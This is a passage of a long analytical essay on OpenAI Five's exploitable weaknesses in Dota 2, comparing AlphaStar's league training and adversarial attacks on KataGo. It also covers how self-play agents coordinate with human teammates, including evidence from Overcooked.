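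The wider randomisation that had stopped a test player from beating the bot was a broader kind of repair, which could in principle protect against tactics nobody has thought of yet. But OpenAI did not describe the player's tactics or report whether he later found new ones. The change probably came before The International, where the public still found ways to win. OpenAI Five used the same randomisation, and most people, but not all, found it hard to beat too.

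### Does a stronger agent have fewer weaknesses?

OpenAI never tried to fix these specific weaknesses in OpenAI Five. It ended the training run the day after the Arena closed, so the agents never trained against the strategies that had beaten them. The closest it came to a second attempt was Rerun, the retrained agent that won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

Rerun needed about a fifth of the computing power used to train OpenAI Five, because it trained on the finished version of the game from the start. It trained with a horizon of six minutes instead of 14, which is further evidence that a long horizon was not essential for strong play. OpenAI wanted to check that its final code could reproduce OpenAI Five's skill, and stopped training Rerun once it had surpassed OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues thought Rerun would have kept improving.

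"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports no games between Rerun and humans, and no test of Rerun against split-pushing or invisible heroes. Rerun's win rate against OpenAI Five tells us little about how it would handle either tactic, because OpenAI Five did not play like the human team that won ten games. OpenAI's earlier results show that such a comparison can be misleading, since the April 2019 version of OpenAI Five almost never lost to the August 2018 version, yet human players could still use invisibility against the newer one.

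Rerun had the same scripts, the same rewards and the same kind of opponents as OpenAI Five, so it could easily have had the same weaknesses. Or it may have learned a different style that happened to avoid some of them. OpenAI could have found out by opening a second Arena.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind, which was working on StarCraft II at the same time, approached the problem differently. StarCraft II is a one-on-one game in which each player builds an economy and an army. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents, so it added opponents to expose their weaknesses. It compares these opponents to friends who help a player practise against a particular strategy, whether or not that strategy would beat anyone else.

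Vinyals and colleagues call the whole group a league. It had three kinds of agent:

| Kind of agent | Number | Opponents in training | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main agents | 3 | Themselves and all past players, especially those that beat them | To win against everyone |
| Main exploiters | 3 | The current main agents | To find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | To find weaknesses shared by the whole league |

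DeepMind regularly reset the exploiters to an early version trained only to imitate human games, so that they could search for new tricks instead of slowly turning into more good all-round players. Over 44 days, DeepMind saved copies of almost 900 players in the league and trained the main agents against this growing collection.

Adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating in DeepMind's small-scale experiments, from 1540 without exploiters to 1693 with main exploiters and 1824 with both kinds. On a separate measure of how hard the whole league was to exploit, main agents alone scored 6%, and leagues with exploiters scored far higher. In the full training run, the main agents also improved over time against test opponents that followed particular human strategies and had never been part of the league.

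Human games also helped AlphaStar. It started by imitating human players, and its training later penalised it for straying too far from their style. The training also rewarded some agents for following an opening taken from a human game. An agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149. OpenAI Five shows that self-play can produce professional-level play without human examples, but AlphaStar's method made sure its agents met human strategies they might never have discovered themselves.

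AlphaStar reached a higher rating than 99.8% of ranked human players. Like OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate, this figure does not measure worst-case performance. AlphaStar played anonymously, so opponents did not know they were facing a program and could not plan a series of games against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure" how exploitable it was under repeated play. The professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz said in DeepMind's post that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. The Arena was a harder test of exploitability because people knew they were playing OpenAI Five and could try again.

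A league also takes a lot of computing power, since nine of its 12 agents exist only to train the other three. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, trained a StarCraft II league with far less computing power and found that the exploiters could not keep up with the main agent. An exploiter that always loses doesn't expose any weaknesses for the main agent to fix. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a later attempt to improve on AlphaStar, gave each exploiter a specific goal, which made the exploiters much better at finding weaknesses.

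### The attacks on KataGo

The most thorough search for weaknesses in a self-play agent was in Go, a board game in which players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They reasoned that self-play would already have removed the easy exploits, so they trained a second program to look for harder ones.

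Wang and colleagues trained their attacker by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. The researchers later also increased the number of positions KataGo examined before each move.

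The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too soon. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then blocked this method with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

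The ring attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. At 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rare among very skilled players.

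One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In both Go and Dota 2, people beat an agent that was normally far too strong for them by steering the game into positions it handled badly.

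OpenAI Five's weaknesses seem to have been easier to find than KataGo's weakness in Go, though Dota 2 also offers far more kinds of unusual strategy. People had used KataGo for years without discovering the ring attack, and training the attacker took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. In the Arena, human players found a way to beat OpenAI Five within 78 hours, without a copy of the network to study.

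### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This stopped the original attacker, which lost all 50 of its games against a May 2023 version that examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training against the new versions, the attacker won 47% of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, still by building rings but in a slightly different way.

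*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was the developer's own, which by then had been running for much longer. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It was chosen because KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas, and its developer suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise.

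New attackers beat all three:

| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | New kind of ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Luring KataGo into giving away two stones that it then cannot recapture for | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
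| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker did badly once KataGo examined more positions. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program. Humans also find the various rings much alike and equally easy to deal with. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise the particular rings it had met without learning that rings in general can be captured.

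Tseng and colleagues conclude that the network type did not cause the weaknesses and that self-play is a likely cause. An agent whose only opponent plays exactly as it does has little incentive to explore, and it can settle on a way of judging positions that works only against itself. Because every program they tested had learned by self-play, they could not rule out that neural networks in general are the cause. Testing this would require training an equally strong program without self-play and attacking it.

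These results suggest that OpenAI could have stopped the ten-win strategy fairly easily by also training OpenAI Five against opponents that used it. In Go, protecting a program against a known attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defences. But the results also suggest that a slightly different version of the strategy might then have worked, and OpenAI would have had to run another Arena to find out.

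Tseng and colleagues propose generating many more attacks more efficiently, or training with a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while people attack it. OpenAI froze its policy, so players had 78 hours to refine whatever worked. A policy that learned from each defeat would have changed as players attacked it, provided OpenAI gave the human games enough extra weight to affect training alongside millions of self-play games.

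### Results from 2026

Recent work shows that self-play can produce agents that hold up well in public. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The agent learned without human examples, additional rewards for intermediate goals or a league. It then led the public one-against-one rankings for two months and beat the strongest human players. People had far more time to find a weakness than they did in the Arena. But a top ranking depends on results against all opponents, so a rare opponent with a reliable trick would hardly affect it.

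Direct tests for weaknesses have been less encouraging. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) examines agents trained by self-play on small games, including simple forms of poker, and finds that they do much worse when an adversary chooses which moves to forbid than when the moves are forbidden at random. In one family of poker games, the adversary's bans did 2.2 times as much harm as random ones in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531, and the agents did not recover with further training. Human opponents in Dota 2 cannot forbid moves, but they can make an agent's usual moves useless, as the split-pushers did by refusing to fight.

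*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a closer parallel, comparing several training methods on a two-player fighting game. The researchers froze each trained agent and trained an exploiter against it, much as Wang and colleagues had done with KataGo. An agent trained only as a single player was easier to exploit than agents trained in a league or with policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that repeatedly adds the best reply to a mixture of all the strategies found so far. But the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every agent, so none was close to an equilibrium. Human testers also beat the agents fairly consistently, without an exploiter's long training. The agents defended sensibly when attacked, but people won by staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

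## How did it play with humans on its team?

After the match against OG at the Finals, OpenAI staged a game between two teams, each made up of two Dota 2 commentators and three agents. Jorien "Sheever" van der Heijden and William "Blitz" Lee played against Austin "Capitalist" Walsh and Owen "ODPixel" Davies. Blitz and Capitalist had already played against the agents as part of the human team at the Benchmark in August 2018.

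### The game at the Finals

OpenAI paid little attention to the result. Its announcement two days later names the players but not the winners, and Berner and colleagues leave the game out of their list of matches. Accounts disagree on how many games there were. Vazquez (2019), in *A.I.-Powered Dota 2 Team Beats World Champions, Now Taking On Challengers*, describes a single cooperative match, while WIN.gg calls it a series. gwern, who was following the broadcast, complained about the play "after 59 minutes of this". If that was one game, it outlasted OpenAI Five's longest game against a professional team, which took 52:29, but the 59 minutes may include the draft and breaks.

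Knowing which team won would not tell us much about how well the agents worked with people, because both teams had three copies of the same policy. If the agents had been bad teammates, both teams would have played worse, and one would still have won. The teams differed only in their heroes, their side of the map and their two humans, so the result mostly depended on those and on luck.

Sheever, one of the human players, told OpenAI afterwards that it "actually felt nice" to play with the agents. When an agent's Viper died trying to help her, she joked that Viper had assumed she knew what she was doing, when she obviously didn't, and that human teammates rarely believed in her like that.

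Sheever's story could describe a deliberate sacrifice, since the agents had trained with shared rewards and could gain from dying for a teammate. It could equally describe a mistake, because in training a teammate who started a fight was always a copy of the same policy. Viper may have joined a fight that would have gone well if a copy had been controlling Sheever's hero. Sheever doesn't say whether Viper's death achieved anything, which would help a little in deciding between the two.

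OpenAI also reported that its testers felt supported by the agents, learned from playing beside them and generally had fun. It did not say how many testers there were, how good they were at Dota 2 or what it had asked them. Berner and colleagues thank 18 playtesters by name, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI, but don't say which ones played alongside the agents. Nobody seems to have checked whether the testers played better afterwards.

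The feeling of support is plausible, though. In December 2018, OpenAI let the agents use consumable items, such as healing items, on their allies. The training rewards included up to 2 points for changes in a hero's health, and with team spirit at 1, all five heroes shared this reward equally. An agent therefore earned as much from restoring a teammate's health as from restoring the same share of its own. The agents were also quick to join fights across the map, so a human in trouble could often expect teammates to arrive.

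During the game, the commentators described some of the agents' behaviour as weird and sometimes inexplicable, according to Statt in *Get destroyed by OpenAI’s masterful Dota 2 bots this weekend*. Statt still concluded that the agents played well with humans and could teach them something. He supports this with OpenAI's own summary of the testers' reports, so his article adds little independent evidence on this point.

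Some spectators were unimpressed. gwern found the game "pretty boring" and compared it to earlier events in which Go players teamed up with DeepMind's AlphaGo. Another commenter decided to go to bed on learning that the promised surprise was a cooperative game. gwern also joked that the agents need not fear losing their jobs to "centaurs", a chess term for a human and a program that play as a team, and wrote of feeling increasingly embarrassed on humanity's behalf.

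gwern evidently thought the humans were the weak part of each team. That is very likely, since the agents had just beaten the world champions and the humans were commentators. But if so, the game was a poor advertisement for mixed teams as a way to play better Dota 2. A team of five agents would almost certainly have beaten either side.

### The Arena's cooperative mode

The public could play alongside the agents five days later. The Register initially reported that cooperative play was open only to people who had attended the Finals and had a registration code on the back of their passes. OpenAI's announcement offered both competitive and cooperative play to anyone who registered, and Vazquez lists three options: a full human team against the agents, cooperative play with friends, and cooperative play alone.

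Statt explains that one or more humans played alongside agents against a full team of five agents. Someone who signed up alone would therefore have played in a game where OpenAI Five controlled the other nine heroes. WIN.gg compares the mode to the game at the Finals, but the comparison seems to be about the mixed teams, not their opponents.

More people chose the cooperative mode than the competitive one, and they played almost five times as many games. The difference in games is partly because a cooperative team needed only one person, while a competitive team needed five who were free at the same time.

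Statt warned his readers not to expect to win many games in the Arena, if any, because the April 2019 version had so easily beaten the one from the previous August. This was good advice for the competitive mode, but it applies less well to cooperative games, in which the human's teammates were also the April 2019 version.

The human players could not discuss anything with their AI teammates, and the agents could not send each other messages. Berner and colleagues' list of everything an agent observed includes neither chat messages nor the map signals players use to call for help or propose an attack. None of the actions they describe sends a message.

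A human could therefore influence the agents only through actions in the game, such as moving a hero or attacking someone. To coordinate, the human could either watch the agents and join in, or start something and hope that they would follow, as Viper had followed Sheever. Following the agents was probably difficult, because they moved between lanes much more often than human players do and gave no warning.

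OpenAI had small networks that could have helped human teammates by predicting, from the agents' internal state, which building a hero was likely to attack next. In nadipity's question session, Jonathan Raiman linked to a video of the first OG game in which lines on the map connect each hero to its predicted targets. A human teammate with such a map would have known where the agents were probably heading, often a minute in advance. OpenAI's description of the cooperative mode does not mention such a display.

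Scripts controlled the team's only courier and decided which heroes bought wards. Berner and colleagues don't explain what these scripts did when a human controlled one of the heroes. The human could have competed with a script for control of the courier, or bought wards that an agent was also about to buy.

OpenAI published no survey of how the Arena's players dealt with all this, or whether they felt helped, ignored or left behind. It published testimony only from a commentator it had invited and from its own testers, all of which was available before the Arena opened.

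### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI described OpenAI Five's ability to play with human teammates as "rudimentary". It also called this ability "zero-shot transfer learning", because the agents had trained only in games where copies of themselves controlled all the heroes. OpenAI had previously assumed that playing with humans would require dedicated training.

OpenAI Five's agents kept playing recognisable Dota 2 with humans on their team, and people were willing to play tens of thousands of games with them. The agents had never trained with human teammates, so they could have frozen, wandered off or waited for help that never came.

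OpenAI also wrote that it was hopeful future AI systems could greatly benefit people, "given active development effort", because turning a competitive system into a cooperative one had been easy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Statt that collaboration was one of the more positive visions of the future, in which AI would "make humans better" and let them have more fun and more impact. The Finals and the testers' reports offer some support for the claim about fun. They don't show that the agents made anyone better at Dota 2 or cooperated beyond playing their own heroes well.

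OpenAI seems to have recognised that there was more to do. At the end of the same announcement, it listed "true human-AI cooperation" among the things that further work with Dota 2 might help achieve.

### Good players and good teammates

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) makes the main objection to reading much into the mixed teams' results. It accepts that teams of humans and AI did well in Dota 2 and in a capture-the-flag game, but argues that "the advantage may come from the AI system's individual ability". Vazquez's joke welcoming "our robot carries" fits this explanation. A carry in Dota 2 is a hero who becomes strong enough to win the game for the rest of the team, so a carry's teammates may win many games even if the carry takes little account of them.

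The paper also explains why success against humans does not imply success with them. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, suppose an agent chooses the move that works best against a perfect opponent. If the human opponent then makes a mistake, the agent does even better than it expected. (OpenAI Five's losses in the Arena don't contradict this. Its training had not prepared it for the best replies to its own play, so some human strategies worked better than it expected.)

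A teammate's mistakes hurt an agent's chances of winning, unlike an opponent's. Suppose an agent can choose between a bold attack and a safe one. The bold attack gives its team a 90% chance of winning if its teammate follows up correctly and 30% if not, while the safe attack gives 70% whatever the teammate does. An agent that has only played with copies of itself will choose the bold attack, because a copy reliably follows up. If a human follows up only half the time, the bold attack gives the team a 60% chance of winning, so the safe attack would have been better.

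An agent could make this kind of mistake regularly and still be a very welcome teammate. If a human wins 40% of the time with their usual teammates in the same position, winning 60% with the agents feels like excellent support, and the human can't tell that 70% was possible. So the testers could easily have given the same reports even if the agents made poor choices.

A good win rate doesn't establish that an agent works well with human teammates, as a study of another five-a-side game, Honor of Kings, shows. In *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (2020), one agent joined four highly ranked humans against five humans of the same rank. With the agent playing the hero DiaoChan, its team won 70% of 40 games, and the agent did more than 30% of the team's damage to enemy heroes. The researchers conclude that their agent collaborates very well, and attribute this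 to its training on human games. They may be right, since that training gave it experience of human teammates, but an agent that simply played its own hero extremely well could have produced the same two figures.

### What OpenAI could have measured

The Arena was better suited to studying cooperation than the game at the Finals because its mixed teams all faced the same opponent. Human teams in the competitive mode faced that opponent too, so the two modes together covered every possible number of humans on a team. Five agents win half their games on average against five copies of themselves, and teams of five humans won 0.6% of their games against the agents. OpenAI published no win rates for the mixed teams, although it had more than 35,000 games to calculate them from.

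A simple calculation shows how such figures could have been used. Five agents have odds of 1 to 1 against five copies, and the human teams in the Arena had odds of about 1 to 172. If every human who replaced an agent reduced the team's odds by the same factor, that factor would be about 2.8, since 2.8 multiplied by itself five times is about 172. The win rates would then be:

| Humans on the team | Agents on the team | Chance of beating five agents |
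| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 26% |
| 2 | 3 | 11% |
| 3 | 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6% |

The middle four rows are a baseline for comparison, not estimates of what happened. For example, if teams with one human had won only 10% of their games, adding the first human would have done more harm than the baseline predicts, possibly because the agents relied on all their teammates being copies of themselves. If those teams had won 40%, the agents would have coped with a human teammate better than predicted.

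Even then, other explanations would have been possible. People chose which mode to play, so those who played with four agents may have been weaker or stronger than those who formed full teams. Some may also have left games early, as many did in the competitive mode. OpenAI could have addressed the first problem by comparing the results of people who played both modes.

Games with four agents and a fifth hero who stood in the base would also have been a useful comparison. If a team with an active human did no better, the human was contributing nothing. Games with a weaker agent as the fifth player would have helped too. If the team did much better with an older version of OpenAI Five than with a human who was equally strong alone, the agents probably worked less well with people than with something similar to themselves.

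*Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (2023) describes a later experiment of roughly this kind in Honor of Kings. Thirty experienced players joined different types of agent against one fixed team. They rated their teammates after each test without being told which type they had. The stronger players also played on teams with two and three humans.

To find out whether OpenAI Five's agents played differently with a human teammate, OpenAI would have had to compare their actions in similar situations with humans and with copies of themselves as teammates. Win rates and ratings would not be enough. While the Arena was open, a participant in nadipity's session asked whether the agents acted more often because a human teammate made the game less certain. A developer replied that the team had not fully researched the cooperative mode or how the agents behaved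 differently in it, and expected the weekend's games to provide interesting data.

Raiman said in the same session that OpenAI planned to publish recordings and an analysis of the Arena, including the cooperative games. The results OpenAI announced on 22 April included the number of cooperative games but not how many the mixed teams had won, and the technical paper that December covered only the competitive mode. One developer said during the session that he would love to explore cooperation with humans further, but another said the Dota team had no immediate plans to work on it.

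## Could OpenAI Five tell a human teammate from a copy of itself?

OpenAI Five's agents had no input that showed whether a human or a network was controlling a hero. They could have detected a human teammate only indirectly, from how the teammate played or from gaps in the data about the teammate's hero. Nobody has published a test of whether they did.

### What the agents received about a teammate

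Berner and colleagues list every input to the final system. The inputs covered up to 189 units at once: five heroes, 30 creeps, 21 buildings, 30 wards and a courier for each team, plus 15 neutral monsters. Each unit came with 43 numbers, such as its position, its attack damage and its health at each of the last 16 decisions. Two of the 43 were yes-or-no flags for whether the unit was on the agent's team and whether it was neutral. Heroes had another 25 numbers, including their level and how often they had died. Allied heroes had 211 more, mostly a small map of where they could walk.

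None of these numbers showed who was controlling the hero. When the agents played with Sheever at the Finals, her hero took one of the five places for allied heroes, and nothing in the list suggests that its team flag differed from a copy's. The distinction between ally and enemy therefore came from Dota 2's team assignments, and a human on the agents' team counted as an ally.

The flag alone did not make the agents helpful. It also applied to their own creeps, and OpenAI's training rewards included 0.15 for a "deny", killing one of your own creeps so that the enemy gains less from it. The agents protected or killed an ally depending on which had earned rewards in training. Protecting allied heroes usually had, because of team spirit. When playing with a human, the agents still did what had worked when a copy controlled the teammate's hero.

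### What changed when a human took a place

Some of the agents' inputs about allied heroes made sense only for heroes that followed OpenAI's scripts. These inputs included a code for each ally's planned list of items, another for the next item it would buy, seven other purchasing settings and three numbers for its assigned lanes. A human teammate has no scripted list and may not have decided what to buy next.

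OpenAI had to put something in these places when a human joined the team. It could have entered the standard list for the hero, but then the agents would often have received the wrong next item, although they could still see what the human owned. If it left the entries blank instead, the human's hero might have looked different from the start of the game from every ally the agents had trained with. Berner and colleagues don't say what OpenAI did, and nobody asked about it in nadipity's question session. The lane assignments probably mattered least, because they applied for only part of each training game.

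A blank entry would have been an accidental marker for humans. The agents could not have learned what it meant, but it might still have affected their play. OpenAI once found that 128 numbers in the network, left over from an abandoned experiment, affected play even though they were the same in every game and so carried no information about it. When a team member replaced them with zeros, the altered version won about 55% of its games against the original, while random changes to them made it worse. Berner and colleagues could not explain why zeros helped.

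The copies also shared information in a way that a human could not. They could not send messages, but the final system had a step called a "cross-hero pool". Each copy first condensed its observations into a long list of numbers. For each position in the first quarter of the list, the program took the largest of the five copies' values and gave it to all five. If the values at one position were 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, every copy continued with 0.9.

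This let a copy use information that only a teammate's network had received, such as the teammate's previous action. In principle, it could learn that a teammate had just ordered an attack before the attack was obvious on the map. A human's hero had no network to supply these numbers. OpenAI could have pooled the values of the remaining agents only. In the example, this would have changed 0.9 to 0.4 if the human had replaced the second copy. OpenAI could also have run an extra copy on the human hero's data and ignored the actions it chose. That copy's "previous action" would then have been either empty or something the human had not done.

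The pool may not have mattered much. Only a small part of the observations differed between heroes. Berner and colleagues never tested the agents without that part, but they think the agents may not have needed it.

A human teammate could also have disrupted ward buying. The script left this job to the heroes whose networks predicted the lowest final wealth. If the human's hero was going to be the poorest, perhaps none of the agents would have predicted the lowest rank for itself, and the script might have left the wards to a human who did not know about the arrangement. An extra copy running in the background could have made the prediction for the human's hero, but the script still could not have made the human buy anything.

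Raiman and colleagues write that the agents at the Finals could communicate aspects of their plans to their human teammates. The paper doesn't describe how, but the method was probably similar to the researchers' maps of predicted targets from the OG match. This could have made the agents easier to follow, but the agents had no input for a human's plans.

### Noticing a human without a label

An agent's internal state could have reflected how a teammate had been playing, and humans played differently from agents in many visible ways. For example, humans changed lanes less often and saved their strongest abilities for longer. One of the developers said in nadipity's session that when a human and an agent raced for a rune they both expected, the human almost always won. The agents received every visible hero's position more than seven times a second, which is plenty of data for spotting such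 differences.

OpenAI had seen the agents react to things that were missing from their inputs. For example, they left areas hit by Sniper's Shrapnel because their health was falling. The agents could likewise have reacted to the effects of a human teammate's actions. However, they had learned to leave the area when they took damage because Shrapnel appeared in their training games. They had never trained with human teammates, so they had no chance to learn a good response to one.

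Training gave the agents more reason to work out what kind of opponents they had than what kind of teammates. Their teammates always ran the current version, but in one game out of five their opponents ran an older one. No input identified the opponents' version, so an agent could gain by adapting to how the other team played.

The copies in training did not all behave alike, because OpenAI randomised their heroes, items and lanes. A copy might stay in one lane for several minutes because leaving would reduce its reward, and its teammates received the lane assignment as an input. A human might stay there out of habit, so the agents would have seen familiar behaviour without the input that usually accompanied it. They might have responded as they would to a copy with a lane assignment, or quite differently.

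Raiman and colleagues' method could show whether the agents' internal state distinguished human teammates from copies. Researchers would train the small extra network to predict which of the two a particular teammate was. They would not need new games, since they could run recordings from the Arena through the agents, much as Raiman and colleagues did with the first OG match.

If the extra network did no better than guessing, the agents probably had not registered whether a teammate was human or a copy. If it was usually right, the agents had that information but might not have used it. The network might also have learned to recognise weak play rather than human play, so the researchers would need to include games with weaker versions of OpenAI Five.

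### Team labels, expectations and favouritism

An agent that comes to help a teammate may be responding to the team flag, counting on the teammate to do what a copy would do next, or favouring its own kind. Its behaviour in a single game can look the same under each of these explanations, but OpenAI Five's design makes some much more likely than others.

The agents almost certainly told allies from enemies using the team flag or other inputs that depended on teams, such as the extra data about allies. In training, an agent's four allies and five enemies all ran the same policy as the agent or an earlier version of it, so a hero that played like a copy could be on either team.

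The agents also likely played as if their partners would act like copies. This didn't require any explicit belief about the partner, because training made actions more likely if they worked well with copies, including actions that needed a copy's help to succeed. There is some evidence of the same problem with opponents. A developer said in nadipity's session that because the agents only played against themselves, they greatly underestimated how well attacking with all five heroes would work against humans. Copies were evidently better than humans at stopping such an attack.

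OpenAI could have checked whether the agents treated a human teammate as a copy by comparing their estimated chance of winning with the results of mixed-team games. At the start of a game, a human's hero looked the same to the agents as a copy's, apart from any gaps in the inputs. With an even line-up, the agents on a team of four agents and a human would therefore have estimated about a 50% chance of beating five agents. If such teams won only 30% of those games, the estimate was 20 points too high, and part of that error would come from treating the human as a copy. How fast the estimate fell during play would show how quickly the agents took the human's actual performance into account.

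The agents had no built-in label identifying copies, so they couldn't have used one to favour them. Training also discouraged the agents from favouring copies regardless of team. One team's gain was the other's loss, so an agent that went easy on enemy copies would have lost reward.

But the agents never had to choose in training between rescuing a copy and rescuing anyone else, so they had no reason to learn to favour copies or to treat all teammates equally. They could still have helped copies more often as a side effect of learning which rescues succeed. Suppose a copy in trouble runs towards its teammates, while a human runs for the nearest tower. If rescues in training had mostly succeeded when the hero ran towards its teammates, the agents might go to the copy and leave the human. This would look like favouritism to the human, but the agents would also leave a copy that ran for the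 tower.

Without a label distinguishing humans from copies, the agents could at most have favoured teammates who played like them, apart from any effect of blank inputs. It is unknown whether they did. In its announcement after the Finals, OpenAI reported that the testers felt supported, but not whether the agents supported them as much as they supported each other.

### How OpenAI could have tested it

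The basic test would be to replace one copy with a human and compare how the other four agents treat that hero in matched situations. The heroes, items and side of the map would be the same, and the researchers would compare moments when the hero had similar health and similar enemies nearby. They could then measure:

- how often an agent comes to help within five seconds of an enemy attacking the hero
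- how often an agent uses a healing item on the hero, compared with an equally injured copy
- how often other agents join in when the hero starts attacking a building.

A plain swap would change both the inputs and the way the hero plays. To separate the two, OpenAI would need four kinds of game:

| Who controls the fifth hero | Inputs as for a copy | Inputs as for a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy | Normal play, for comparison | Effect of the inputs alone |
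| A human | Effect of the human's play alone | Both effects together |

In the games where a human plays but the agents receive the inputs they would get for a copy, the human would have to buy the items on the script's list, and an extra copy would supply the numbers for the cross-hero pool. If the agents helped less only when they received the inputs for a human, the cause would be OpenAI's software rather than anything the human did.

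Matching the situations themselves would be harder, because humans get into different kinds of trouble than copies do. One solution is to let a human or a copy play normally for 15 minutes and then hand the hero to a simple program that walks it into the same kind of ambush. The hero's behaviour during the ambush would then be identical. If the agents' inputs were also the same, any remaining difference in rescues would probably come from what their internal states had retained from the earlier play.

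OpenAI should also have included an older version of its own agents, about as strong as the human. If the agents helped the older version as rarely as they helped the human, they were probably reacting to weak or unfamiliar play. Rescuing a teammate less often would not necessarily be a mistake, since some rescues lose more than they gain. To check this, the researchers could make an agent attempt the rescue in a randomly chosen half of the cases and see whether the team won more often.

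The test would have needed far fewer resources than the training run. If the agents rescued a copy 60% of the time and a human 50% of the time, about 385 independent cases of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Cases from the same game would count for somewhat less because they share players and heroes. One of the developers in nadipity's session said that 32 processor cores were enough to run a game with OpenAI Five. But OpenAI had no plans to keep the agents open to the public after the Arena, so outside researchers could not easily run the test.

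## How well do agents trained with copies of themselves work with people in controlled tests?

OpenAI never ran a controlled test of how well its agents work with people, but other researchers have tested other self-play agents. In two small games, the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, agents that played very well with copies of themselves often coordinated badly with humans. In Honor of Kings, a game of the same genre as Dota 2, a team of four agents and one strong player did only somewhat worse than a team of five agents, but most players rated the agents as mediocre teammates.

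### Why a partner's habits matter

Suppose two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. They get past if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide. If getting past is worth 1 to each of them and a collision is worth 0, their scores are:

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent keeps right | 0 | 1 |

An agent trained by self-play settles on one side at random. It then scores 1 with every copy of itself, so further training changes nothing. A second agent, trained separately, is just as likely to settle on the other side, so the two have only a 50% chance of being compatible.

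An agent trained through self-play may learn to keep left or to keep right, and nothing in the training favors the side people habitually use. If the agent keeps left with probability p and its human partner does so with probability q, they get past each other with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When people keep right nine times out of ten (q = 0.1), an agent that always keeps left (p = 1) gets past them 10% of the time, and one that always keeps right (p = 0) gets past them 90% of the time.

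When two people walk toward each other in a corridor, both keeping left and both keeping right work equally well, but they collide if one follows the first convention and the other follows the second. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because an equilibrium strategy is safe whichever equilibrium the opponent has learned.

### Overcooked

In 2019 Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues looked for this problem in a simplified version of Overcooked. In their paper, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, they also questioned whether Dota 2's mixed teams showed coordination or only the agents' individual skill. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish. Both earn 20 points per soup. One of the five kitchens is a ring, which the cooks can walk round in either direction as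 long as they both choose the same one.

The researchers trained some agents by self-play with PPO, the procedure OpenAI used, and others in small groups that learned together. They trained a third set with a model of a human cook, which they built by imitation learning from recordings of human pairs.

Carroll and colleagues first tested all the agents with a second human model, built from recordings they had set aside. The self-play agents scored far lower with this partner than with their own copies. Some of the drop was unavoidable because the model was worse at the cooking game than the copies were. To find out how much, the researchers trained another agent directly with the test model. That agent did much better with the model than the self-play agents did, so the model's weaker play could not explain the whole drop.

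Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Overall, their advantage over the self-play agents was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than in the simulated tests. The researchers suspected that people had learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the human model could not do.

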